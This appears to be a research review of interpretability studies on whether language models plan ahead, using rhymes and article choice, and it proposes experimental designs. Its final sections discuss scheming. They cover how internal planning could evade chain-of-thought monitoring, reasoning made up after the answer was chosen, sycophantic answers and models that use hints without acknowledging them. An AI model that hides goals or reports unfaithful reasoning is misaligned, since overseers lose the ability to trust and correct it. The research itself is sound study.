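Maar and colleagues tested rhyming in the same 23 open models they had used in the experiment with elephants and whales. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to calculate steering directions and kept 20 for testing. As with the nouns, they steered a model from one family to another, such as from "-ing" to "-ight", by adding a direction to a single hidden state, this time at the end of the first line.

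They did this for 20 pairs of families and generated 1,000 couplets for each pair. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme without steering. For example, after a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

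The two versions differ from the third word on, and "bathed in a golden" seems to prepare for "light". To measure such preparation, Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and gave the model the rest of that line without the first line. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the test it would get only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that the line came from a poem or had to rhyme with "brick". If the model still produces a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must favour that rhyme.

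The chance level was the average frequency of the other rhyme families, and every model beat it. Lines that models wrote under steering favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

Maar and colleagues interpret this as backward planning in all 23 models. The regeneration test does show that the earlier words in the second line make its rhyme more likely, but the correlated-line account predicts this too. "If you take the time, he'll be friends with" would probably pass the test, because "you" is a likely next word even without the line that ends in "true". The test can't show whether the model had already selected "you" when it wrote "with".

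Steering at the last word of the first line doesn't show that the model plans its rhyme, because it may change the cue rather than a plan. Adding the "-ight" direction to the hidden state at "wing" makes that state more like the one the model would have at "light". When the model attends back to that state, it gets the "-ight" sound, much as if someone had rewritten the first line. A model that chose its rhymes at the last moment would then produce a different rhyme. If it had also learned which words usually follow lines that end in "light", the rest of the second line would change too, and would pass the regeneration test for the new rhyme.

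By contrast, when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model could still attend to "grab it", whose sound had not changed.

### Whether the new line suits the new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test of preparation and got mostly negative results. Qwen-3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and five smaller Qwen-3 models then completed the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", are also counted.

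They then traced how each model reached its rhyme in up to 100 successful couplets. In the larger models, most of the second line seemed to involve little planning. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through this second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and bring forward features for the sound of "stayed", which eventually led to "laid".

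To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the sound features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it also changed.

To test whether those words suited the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line. If it had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often after that line.

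They also repeated the test without steering. The model produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time after the steered line and nearly 100% after the original line. The second figure was bound to be high because the researchers had included only couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the original line prepared better for the original rhyme.

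Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets. However, their claim about forward planning depends on a generous reading of their definition, because the features they changed represent the sound at the end of the first line. The model needs this information to produce a rhyme, whether or not it has chosen a word in advance.

Qwen-3 models also passed Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, so the two studies seem to conflict, probably because their tests differ. The regeneration test omits the first line, so the model must rely on the second line alone, and even slight preparation can show up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model can still attend to the steered sound at the end of the first line, which may be such a strong cue that the words in between hardly matter. Both results would make sense if Qwen-3's lines lean slightly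 towards their rhymes, as the correlated-line account predicts.

Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, features for a particular word, such as "night", were active shortly before the model wrote it. When the researchers steered the models by adding such features to the openings of children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases that suited the word, such as "in the night". But few outputs contained the word, led up to it properly and made sense, and the results depended on how strongly the models were steered.

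### What models store at the line break

The line break is a better place to test for a stored plan than the last word of the first line. The last word has its own sound, whereas any information about the rhyme at the line break must have come from earlier tokens. If researchers change the hidden state at the line break but leave the last word alone, and the rhyme changes, the model must have been using information at the line break, even though it could still have found the original sound by attending to the last word.

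Ma and Rui first trained probes at the line break on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word. In the largest model of each family they tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), these probes clearly outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Their probes on ordinary text had found almost nothing at a similar distance.

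They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, swapping their hidden states should change the rhyme without changing the subject much. After a successful patch, a model that would have rhymed with "fright" wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often, in 100 completions per model and position, patching all layers at once switched the rhyme to that of the other line.

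| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the hidden state at the line break. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probe could detect the rhyme from that state, but changing the state had almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the state may contain information about the rhyme simply because the model attends to the last word, even if the model never uses that information later.

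Patching one layer at a time showed where the information moved in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme. This effect dropped sharply around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to change it. Patching the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where the rhyme switched 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Only five attention heads carried most of the transfer. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme switched 57% of the time. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

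The contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large, but it comes from only five pairs of lines. The prompts also included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers counted only the final rhyme. The experiment shows that Gemma-3-27B stores and uses information about the rhyme at the line break, but it did not test whether this information affects the words before the rhyme.

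Maar and colleagues steered at the line break as well as at the last word. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui had not tested. In both models, it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word but led to similar scores on the measures of planning. So in these models, something at the line break seems to influence the rest of the line.

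They also prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to particular tokens. It still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well when it could attend to either the last word or the line break, but did badly when it could attend to neither. The model can therefore use the line break but does not need it.

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the effect of steering at the line break. At points in four couplets where steering changed the next words, giving the unsteered model only the steered output of these two heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually have a significant effect only near its end. In the "brick" couplet, they helped change "every trick" to "sun and rain" after the model had written "And stood for years, enduring". This looks more like planning the last few words than the whole line.

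### Small models and a corrected replication

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no features at any point in the line that met their two criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step. These features seemed to combine the sound of the rhyme with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

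One would expect this pattern from improvisation, and it contrasts usefully with Claude 3.5 Haiku's because the first line is the same. However, the paper reports only this one couplet in detail, and the method could have missed a plan that was not tied to a specific token.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used cross-layer transcoders to study two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the results at first seemed to support Lindsey and colleagues. ("Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early commitment that the model never corrects.) In one poem, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage", with the last word missing. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" jumped to 0.457 at one position but stayed at about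 0.00000005 at nearly all the others.

Lindsey and colleagues had also found a single effective position, and the first version of the paper presented the result as a replication. Jacopin corrected this in July 2026, after reviews and further experiments. The effective position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the missing word, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku it was the line break. Intervening at the line break had no effect in either of the small models.

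The correction changes what the result means. The prompt already contained every word before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. A feature that promotes "around" will naturally have its greatest effect just before the model chooses the next word.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, confirmed this by adding randomly chosen features. In most cases, these also promoted their own words most strongly at the last token, though by much less. The paper extends the tests to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and has them write whole lines. When Jacopin added a word's features at the line break, the word usually appeared immediately. It was the first word in 703 of one set of 720 lines, and the rhyme six words later was unaffected. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had written a line ending in "green" when that word was added at the line break. The small models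 seemed unable to delay a word in this way.

Jacopin chose these features because they promote particular words, so they may be the wrong ones for finding a plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem whose third line had a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. This is strong evidence that these models don't rely on the line break, and it agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models. Jacopin describes it as a limit on how far the findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku extend, not a refutation of them.

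### Cues, sounds and words

The experiments differ in where the researchers intervened and in what they counted as success.

| Study | Models | Where they intervened | Sample | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | 25 poems for adding a word, one couplet for comparing positions | The line ends in the added word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line, or line break | 1,000 couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhyme families | The line ends in the new rhyme family, and its other words favour that family without the first line |
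| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | Sound features at the end of the first line | Successful rhymes from 985 first lines | The line has the new rhyme, and its other words make that rhyme more likely |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Last word, or line break | Five pairs of first lines, 20 completions each | The line rhymes with the other first line |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features at each earlier position | One couplet reported in detail | Suppressing a feature changes the next word and a later one, and removes the rhyme word |
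| Jacopin, corrected July 2026 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Each token of the prompt | 444 combinations of poem and new rhyme | The added word becomes more probable as the next word |
| Jacopin, September 2026 | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Line break, whole hidden state | 1,260 lines | The line ends in the other poem's rhyme |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results for the last word and the line break are considered separately. Changing the last word alters the rhyme in nearly all the open models, including those in which the line break has no effect. This is expected if the intervention changes the cue that a model attends to when it produces a rhyme. The altered rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning, even when the other words in the line change too.

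The results for the line break still differ between models, and size can't be the whole explanation. Steering at the line break worked in Gemma2 9B, while patching there had no effect in Llama-3.1-70B, a model nearly eight times larger. Tokenization also differs, since the Gemma models treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while the Qwen and Llama models combine them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate and don't rely on the line break. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

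A negative result at the line break also doesn't rule out a plan at another position. A model might select "rabbit" as soon as it processes "grab it", and store the choice at "it". Patching that position would change both the choice and the sound of the first line, so the experiment couldn't separate the plan from the cue.

Even where the line break does matter, the model may store only a sound there. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line that ends in such a word, but not after the second line, when the rhyme is no longer needed. The feature could be a copy of the cue, which specifies the sound to match without selecting "light" or "sight". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the features represented particular words, and replacing "rabbit" with "habit" changed the line even though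 both words rhyme with "grab it".

Maar and colleagues tried a similar test on open models. They steered the models between "night" and "light" at the line break, after a first line that ended in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a stored sound would not favour either one. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than it had on the rhyme family. The researchers calculated the steering directions from only a handful of first lines, which they chose because the lines strongly suggested one of the two words, so some of the effect may come from the lines' subject matter. They think that planning for a specific word may emerge as models get larger, and that this kind of steering might work better in a model like Claude Haiku.

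## Which experiments would show planning in a language model

The couplet studies got conflicting results partly because they tested for different things. Psycholinguists have spent decades working out which results have a simpler explanation than prediction, so their designs may offer a common standard. But they built those designs for people reading text, so some of the problems they solved don't arise with language models, and testing models raises new ones.

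| Human design | Confound it removes | Does the logic carry over to models? | What a test of planning must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier processing of the expected word | None, since easy integration gives the same result | Barely. Low surprisal shows only that the model predicts the next token well | Measurements before the word, and an effect on earlier words |
| Matching for plausibility and frequency | The expected word is more common or makes more sense | Yes for frequency. People's plausibility ratings may not match the model's probabilities | The model's own rate of producing each word |
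| Role reversal | The context contains words associated with the expected word | Yes, if the new word order doesn't itself favour the right answer | A change to the plan inside the model |
| Backward associates | The reader notices a relation only after the second word appears | Only for measurements at or after that word | Little, because the mask does the same job at earlier positions |
| Effect on an earlier word, such as "a" or "an" | The later word is easy to integrate | Yes, and the test gets stronger, because the model chooses the earlier word | Evidence that the later word determines the choice, not the context directly |
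| Signals before the word | The later word is easy to integrate | Yes, but earlier words still carry information about later ones | A baseline from the text alone, and an intervention |

Easier processing of an expected word is the least useful result to look for in a model. The equivalent in a model is low surprisal, which every language model is trained to produce, whether or not it represents anything beyond the next word. Backward associates are also much less useful in models than in people, because the causal mask prevents later words from affecting how the model processes earlier ones.

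Matching and role reversal remain useful because they control for learned associations, which models pick up from text at least as readily as people do. But neither method can show planning on its own, because a model might correctly predict "served" from the roles of the waitress and the customer without ever using that prediction to choose an earlier word.

Only the article design tests an effect on an earlier word. It works better in models than in people because a model writes the article itself, while readers can show a prediction only by reacting to an unexpected article. Nine laboratories found no clear sign that readers react this way.

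### Five requirements

A convincing experiment would combine the strengths of these designs. It should meet five requirements:

- The planned word is absent from the prompt.
- Neither frequency nor local association favours the earlier word.
- Reversing who did what to whom changes the plan.
- Intervening on the plan changes the earlier words.
- The changed words make the new target likelier even without the intervention.

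If the prompt contains the planned word, the model may just be copying it. Nainani and colleagues ran into this problem with a programming task that involved finding the lists whose elements were all divisible by a given number. Features that promote "for" were active before the model wrote "==", and suppressing them broke the code. The case met both of their criteria for planning, but "for" was also in the prompt, so they labelled it "can't say".

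Without planning ahead, a model can write "a" by default, or "an" because it often follows the preceding words. The test should therefore rely on "an", the less common form, and both versions of a sentence should have the same last few words before the article.

Role reversal, in which two people in a sentence swap roles, helps to rule out the topic as an explanation for apparent planning. A feature for accounting might raise the probability of "an" without representing "accountant", but its activation should stay much the same after the swap. If the swap changes which noun the model internally represents as a candidate, the model represents more than the topic.

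To show planning, an experiment has to change the model's plan without changing the cue. In the couplets, the cue is the sound at the end of the first line. Changing it altered the rhyme in nearly every model, including those that didn't seem to store a rhyme anywhere else, so this result alone doesn't show planning.

The last requirement separates preparation for the target from changes that merely derail the sentence. Maar and colleagues count planning as successful only if the intermediate words raise the likelihood of the target. One way to measure this is to keep the prompt, turn the intervention off, and compare the two sets of words:

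gain = log₂ P(target | prompt, changed words) − log₂ P(target | prompt, original words)

Suppose researchers insert "boat" into a model that is writing the kite sentence, and it writes "sail a" instead of "fly a". If the model without the intervention gives "boat" a probability of 0.001 after "fly a" and 0.2 after "sail a", the gain is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The gain can be large even if the target remains unlikely, which matters because the prompt may still make the original word more likely.

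A calculation also removes the need to judge whether the words fit. Hanna and Ameisen asked Claude whether the words before a target had adapted to it, but found its answers unreliable and had to judge 100 outputs per model by hand.

The experiments on articles and couplets each meet some of these requirements, but none tested whether reversing the roles in a sentence changes the plan.

### A proposed test with teachers and apprentices

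The items below are a proposal, and the predictions for them are untested. They adapt the descriptions that Hanna and Ameisen used for accountants and other nouns:

- "Someone who teaches a trade is" (a teacher)
- "Someone who is taught a trade is" (an apprentice)

Both descriptions end in "a trade is", so the words just before the article are the same. "Apprentice" appears in neither description and takes "an", the less common article. The "a" in "a trade" might make a model more likely to repeat "a", which would be wrong before "apprentice". "Teacher" is a weaker target because "teaches" is already in the prompt, so most of the evidence would have to come from "apprentice".

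This is not yet a full role reversal, because one sentence has "teaches" and the other "is taught". A model might have learned a link from "taught" to "an". A stricter pair uses the same eight words in both sentences:

- "Someone who teaches another person a trade is"
- "Someone who another person teaches a trade is"

The second sentence is clumsy but useful. "Teaches" is closer to the end than in the first sentence, so a model that gives more weight to nearby words would lean towards "teacher" when the right answer is "apprentice". Nearness therefore can't produce the right answer by accident, whereas it can in the sentences about the waitress and the customer.

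Two more nouns make it possible to vary the role and the article separately:

| | Needs "a" | Needs "an" |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | teacher | instructor |
| Person who learns | trainee | apprentice |

If researchers replace "apprentice" with "trainee" inside the model, the article should change from "an" to "a", even though the role and the subject stay the same. Replacing it with "instructor" changes the role but should leave the article as "an". A direction that represented only learning, or the topic of trades, could not produce both results.

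A model that gives "instructor" a higher probability than "teacher" would write "an" in both the sentence about the person who teaches and the one about the person who learns, even if it planned perfectly. Researchers therefore need to measure the probability each model gives to each noun, with a prompt that calls for no article, such as "The word for someone who teaches a trade is". Suppose a model gives "teacher" a probability of 0.7, "instructor" 0.2 and "mentor" 0.1. For the learner, it gives "apprentice" 0.6, "trainee" 0.25 and "student" 0.15. If the model's choice of article depends on the noun it is going to write, the probability of "an" should be about 0.2 for the person who teaches and 0.6 for the person who learns.

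Another version puts an adjective before the noun. If the completed example at the start of each prompt also has one, as in "Someone who heals sick pets is a caring veterinarian," the model might write "an experienced teacher" and "a young apprentice." Without the adjectives, these nouns would take the opposite articles, so a simple link from "apprentice" to "an" would give the wrong article.

In this version the adjective is the main evidence, since the article depends only on the adjective. But a model could write "young" because the prompt is about someone learning, without having chosen a noun. The adjective is evidence of planning only if it changes when researchers replace the noun inside the model and leave the prompt alone. Even then, the change may come from the general idea of a learner. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, that would count as planning a concept, but it would not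 show that the model had chosen the word "apprentice".

The table compares a planner with two models that don't plan. The word-association model treats the prompt as an unordered set of words and links them directly to the words it writes.

| Test | Planner | Word-association model | Model that always says "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the roles, using the same eight words | "An" is likelier for the person who learns | "An" is equally likely in both sentences | "A" in both |
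| Replace "apprentice" with "trainee" | "An" changes to "a" | The article does not change | "A", as before |
| Replace "apprentice" with "instructor" | Still "an", followed by a different noun | The article does not change, though the noun may | "A", perhaps followed by "instructor" |
| Ask for an adjective, then replace "teacher" with "apprentice" | "An experienced" changes to "a young" | The adjective does not change | "A" before every adjective, even "experienced" |

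A more sophisticated association model could pass the role-reversal test by linking the whole sentence pattern to "an". To check for this, researchers can replace "apprentice" with "trainee" in the model's internal representation. The association model should still say "an" because the sentence itself hasn't changed. A model that always says "a" may still be able to predict the right noun, as some small Qwen-3 models could, so researchers should also supply the right article and see which noun follows.

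The adjective version matters most for the fifth requirement because an adjective can favour one noun over others that take the same article. Changing "an" to "a" makes "trainee" likelier, but it does the same for every other noun that needs "a", so the gain is weak evidence that the model prepared for that particular word. With adjectives, researchers could compare the gain for the target with the gain for a similar noun that they did not insert.

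One pair of sentences is not enough. Models might associate "an" with people on the receiving end of an action, so the set should also include pairs in which the word for the person who acts takes "an". One such pair is "Someone who designs a house for another person is" (an architect) and "Someone who another person designs a house for is" (a client).

### Controls for the interventions

Researchers should compare their intervention with a random one of the same size. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters from English to Chinese. Steering at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of the characters in the output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random intervention of the same size.

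A random direction may be too easy a comparison, because it usually has no particular meaning for the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered another Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense. A random direction of the same size had about a third of the effect of the intended one, but three directions with some structure, including one for a different task, had a slightly larger effect than the intended one. In a Llama model steered to translate into Spanish, only the intended direction worked well. For the apprentice items, "trainee" and "instructor" would be meaningful comparisons.

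Researchers should also intervene at positions where they expect no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that patching the comma had almost no effect, although it sits between the last word of the first line and the line break. Replacing the state at the last word with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, did not produce the new rhyme either.

If researchers running the article test copy the hidden states at "is" from the other prompt in every layer, the next token will automatically be the other prompt's article, because the model calculates its output from those states. That result would not be evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen note this effect of patching in their animal experiment, where it did not matter because the animal came several words later. For the apprentice items, researchers could copy only the states at "a trade", which appears in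 both prompts, and then check whether the change reaches the article through attention.

The prompts used to calculate a steering direction should differ from the prompts used to test it. Srivastav calculated the direction from 20,000 pairs of sentences in one collection of text and tested it on sentences from another. The layer and position should also be chosen on separate prompts. Maar and colleagues used whichever combination of layer and position gave the largest intended effect for each model and pair of categories. This is a reasonable way to find out whether steering can work, but a model with 40 layers and three possible positions has 120 combinations. If steering had no effect, about six of them would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Researchers could choose the combination using one set of nouns and report results for another.

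Many completions of a few prompts can make an experiment look larger than it is. Ma and Rui had only five pairs of lines, so they treated the pair as the independent unit. At the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Their confidence interval is therefore about as wide as 40 independent completions would give, although they generated 100.

With five pairs of sentences, all five would have to change in the predicted direction to pass even a simple one-sided test, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32. With 40 pairs, 26 would be enough. Forty pairs of roles with clear nouns and the right articles may be hard to write, but sampling more answers from the same few pairs can't replace them.

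Before the main experiment, the researchers should choose the nouns, layers, positions, intervention strengths and statistical tests. They also need a rule for discarding nonsensical output. In one of Nainani and colleagues' programming examples, suppressing a feature made the model write little except "the". This removed the later word and changed everything before it, so a rule that checked only for those two changes would count it as evidence of planning.

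### Plans spread over many features

The standard could miss a real plan if the model stores it in many places. Maar and colleagues think the model probably does this when answering questions, because steering a single position and layer restored only part of the target noun's normal frequency.

Changing only a few components of a model can mislead researchers by missing a mechanism that is spread across several. Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Changing any single head had no measurable effect, and changing the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word did almost nothing. But changing the top five together switched the rhyme 46% of the time.

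Nainani and colleagues partly allow for this by suppressing groups of about 50 features that point to the same later token. Even so, they could label only 24 of 60 programming tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

Copying whole hidden states at several positions would capture more of a distributed plan, because researchers would not have to identify its parts. But the copy would also include the topic, the roles and anything else that differs between the prompts. The most informative comparison would then be between prompts that lead to "apprentice" and prompts that lead to "trainee", since these can be nearly identical in everything else.

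A failed intervention is also more informative if the researchers have shown that the same method can find information they know the model uses. Shih and colleagues made this kind of check possible by training models to keep track of a changing state and write down each step. In one version of the task, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect of editing the state. In another, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but four connections together accounted for about 69%. Both models clearly used the state, so the failure of a narrow intervention would have reflected a limitation of the method.

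A model that fails the five requirements may still plan, so they are not a definition of planning. Failing them would mean only that the experiment hasn't shown planning.

### Behaviour created by strong steering

An intervention can also change a model's output through a mechanism that the model never uses by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push hidden states outside their normal range, which is sometimes harmless but can activate such a mechanism. The paper reports that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by as much as 15 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

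Shih and colleagues measured how far outside the normal range effective steering can go. Their steering directions were 77 times as large as the natural difference between the relevant prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. At these sizes, steering had 54% of the effect of copying the right states through all the remaining layers in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. At the natural size, it had less than 2%. They chose one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, so the figures may not be typical, but the results show that steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

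In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence but could produce the right answer when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Measuring the distance between the altered state and the nearest natural ones was not a reliable way to tell which successes depended on these pathways, and in a task about choosing "he" or "she" it did worse than chance.

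The risk was greatest for methods that search for the direction that best produces the desired output. In the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100% of one such method's successes came mainly through the added pathways, as long as these pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. This is a reason to calculate the direction for "apprentice" from natural prompts instead of searching for one that produces "an".

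The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Copying whole states never produced a success that relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and at most 0.2% of successes from steering with average differences relied heavily on such neurons. However, the check misses almost all wrong-mechanism successes when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80 to 94% when the added pathways pushed neurons outside their range.

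For the apprentice items, researchers could first suppress the noun the model has already selected, then copy states from natural prompts, and only then try stronger steering. They should report the effect at several strengths, including the natural size. A weak effect at the natural size would not rule out a plan, since the model may hold the rest of the plan at other positions. An effect that appears only at many times the natural size would be poor evidence that the model plans unaided.

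Another useful test is whether the model uses the inserted noun according to its meaning. Shih and colleagues tested this in their state-tracking task by editing the stored state and varying the next instruction. The models applied each instruction to the edited state, which a simple push towards one answer would not explain. The equivalent here is to insert "apprentice" in contexts that need different words before it. After "Someone who is taught a trade is", the insertion should raise the probability of "an". After "People who are taught a trade are", it should lead to "apprentices" with no article. If it raises the probability of "an" in both, it is probably acting on the article directly.

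Finally, researchers can look for the same relationship without intervening. Across new descriptions, a stronger representation of "apprentice" before the article should go with a higher probability of "an", even among prompts that make the noun equally predictable. This evidence is only correlational, but it comes from the model's ordinary behaviour, so strong steering can't have created it.

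## What word-level planning says about deception and goals

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have chosen "rabbit" before writing the words that lead up to it. A model might also plan its words towards a more serious goal, such as getting a user to believe something false. Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, AI safety researchers' term for a model working towards a secret goal without alerting the people who monitor it.

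The argument from planning words to deceiving people needs four premises:

- A model can hold a target that it has not stated.
- It can choose earlier text to reach that target.
- It can do this for outcomes, such as what a reader believes, as well as for words.
- It can hide the target from people who read its text.

The experiments on words support the premises that a model can represent a target it hasn't yet stated and that this target can affect the text before it, though only in some models and mostly over short distances. Suppressing the representation of "rabbit" changed the words before it, and suppressing "accountant" made "an" less likely.

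Experiments on word-level planning provide little evidence about whether models can plan for outcomes, such as changing a reader's belief. A model reaches a target word by writing it, but a reader's belief also depends on the reader, and many different texts could produce it. If models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, success with articles or rhymes doesn't imply success with persuasion. The experiments also provide no evidence about whether models hide their plans. The model leaves "rabbit" unstated for a few words only because the word belongs later in the text, and then writes it.

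Hanna and Ameisen still see a reason for concern. Other researchers have induced scheming in models and caught it by reading the models' written reasoning. A model that could plan well internally wouldn't need to write its plan down, so this check would fail. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but planning improved with size, and they conclude that planning is worth monitoring as models grow.

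A misleading answer requires no lookahead. A model asked whether a dangerous product is safe can mislead with the single word "yes" because it has learned to agree with users. A model can also deceive by following a plan written out in its reasoning. And choosing a rhyme requires no goal beyond the end of the line. Word-level planning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. It matters mainly as evidence about how much a model can work out without writing it down.

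### Answers chosen before the reasoning

Some evidence about outcomes comes from models that explain their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint and found that it made up reasoning that agreed with the hint. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares this to rhyming, because Claude starts with the number and then finds steps that lead to it.

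In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early decisions in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers used the hidden state at the colon to predict the model's final answer.

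A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Written reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on the logic questions, so they probably worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

An easy question nearly determines its answer, so a probe that predicts the answer well could be detecting the question rather than the model's decision. The researchers therefore steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than steering by the same amount in random directions. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In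 other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

The false claim about Messi looks like backward planning for an answer, but the steering could have produced the claim and the "yes" separately, because the researchers steered at every token the model wrote, including the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a direct effect on the answer, and suggest stopping the steering before the model gives it. They also think the direction represents general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than a chosen answer. A model steered to treat everything as plausible might well get Messi's sport wrong without planning toward an answer.

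The early answers could also still change. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task in every model. In one reasoning model (a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers), the probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

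### Hints that models use without mentioning

Experiments with hints come closer to testing the premise about hiding, because researchers can check whether a model mentions what changed its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young (2026) reports their main result in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

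Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A judge model classified their reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the judge's standard was looser. With a different classifier, the overall rate was 82.6%.

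The pattern across hints doesn't look much like concealment. Models acknowledged a hint from "unauthorized access" to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a hint that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. A model trying to hide misconduct should acknowledge the "unauthorized" hint less often than the other. But the "unauthorized" hint also told models to use the information, which may have prompted them to mention it.

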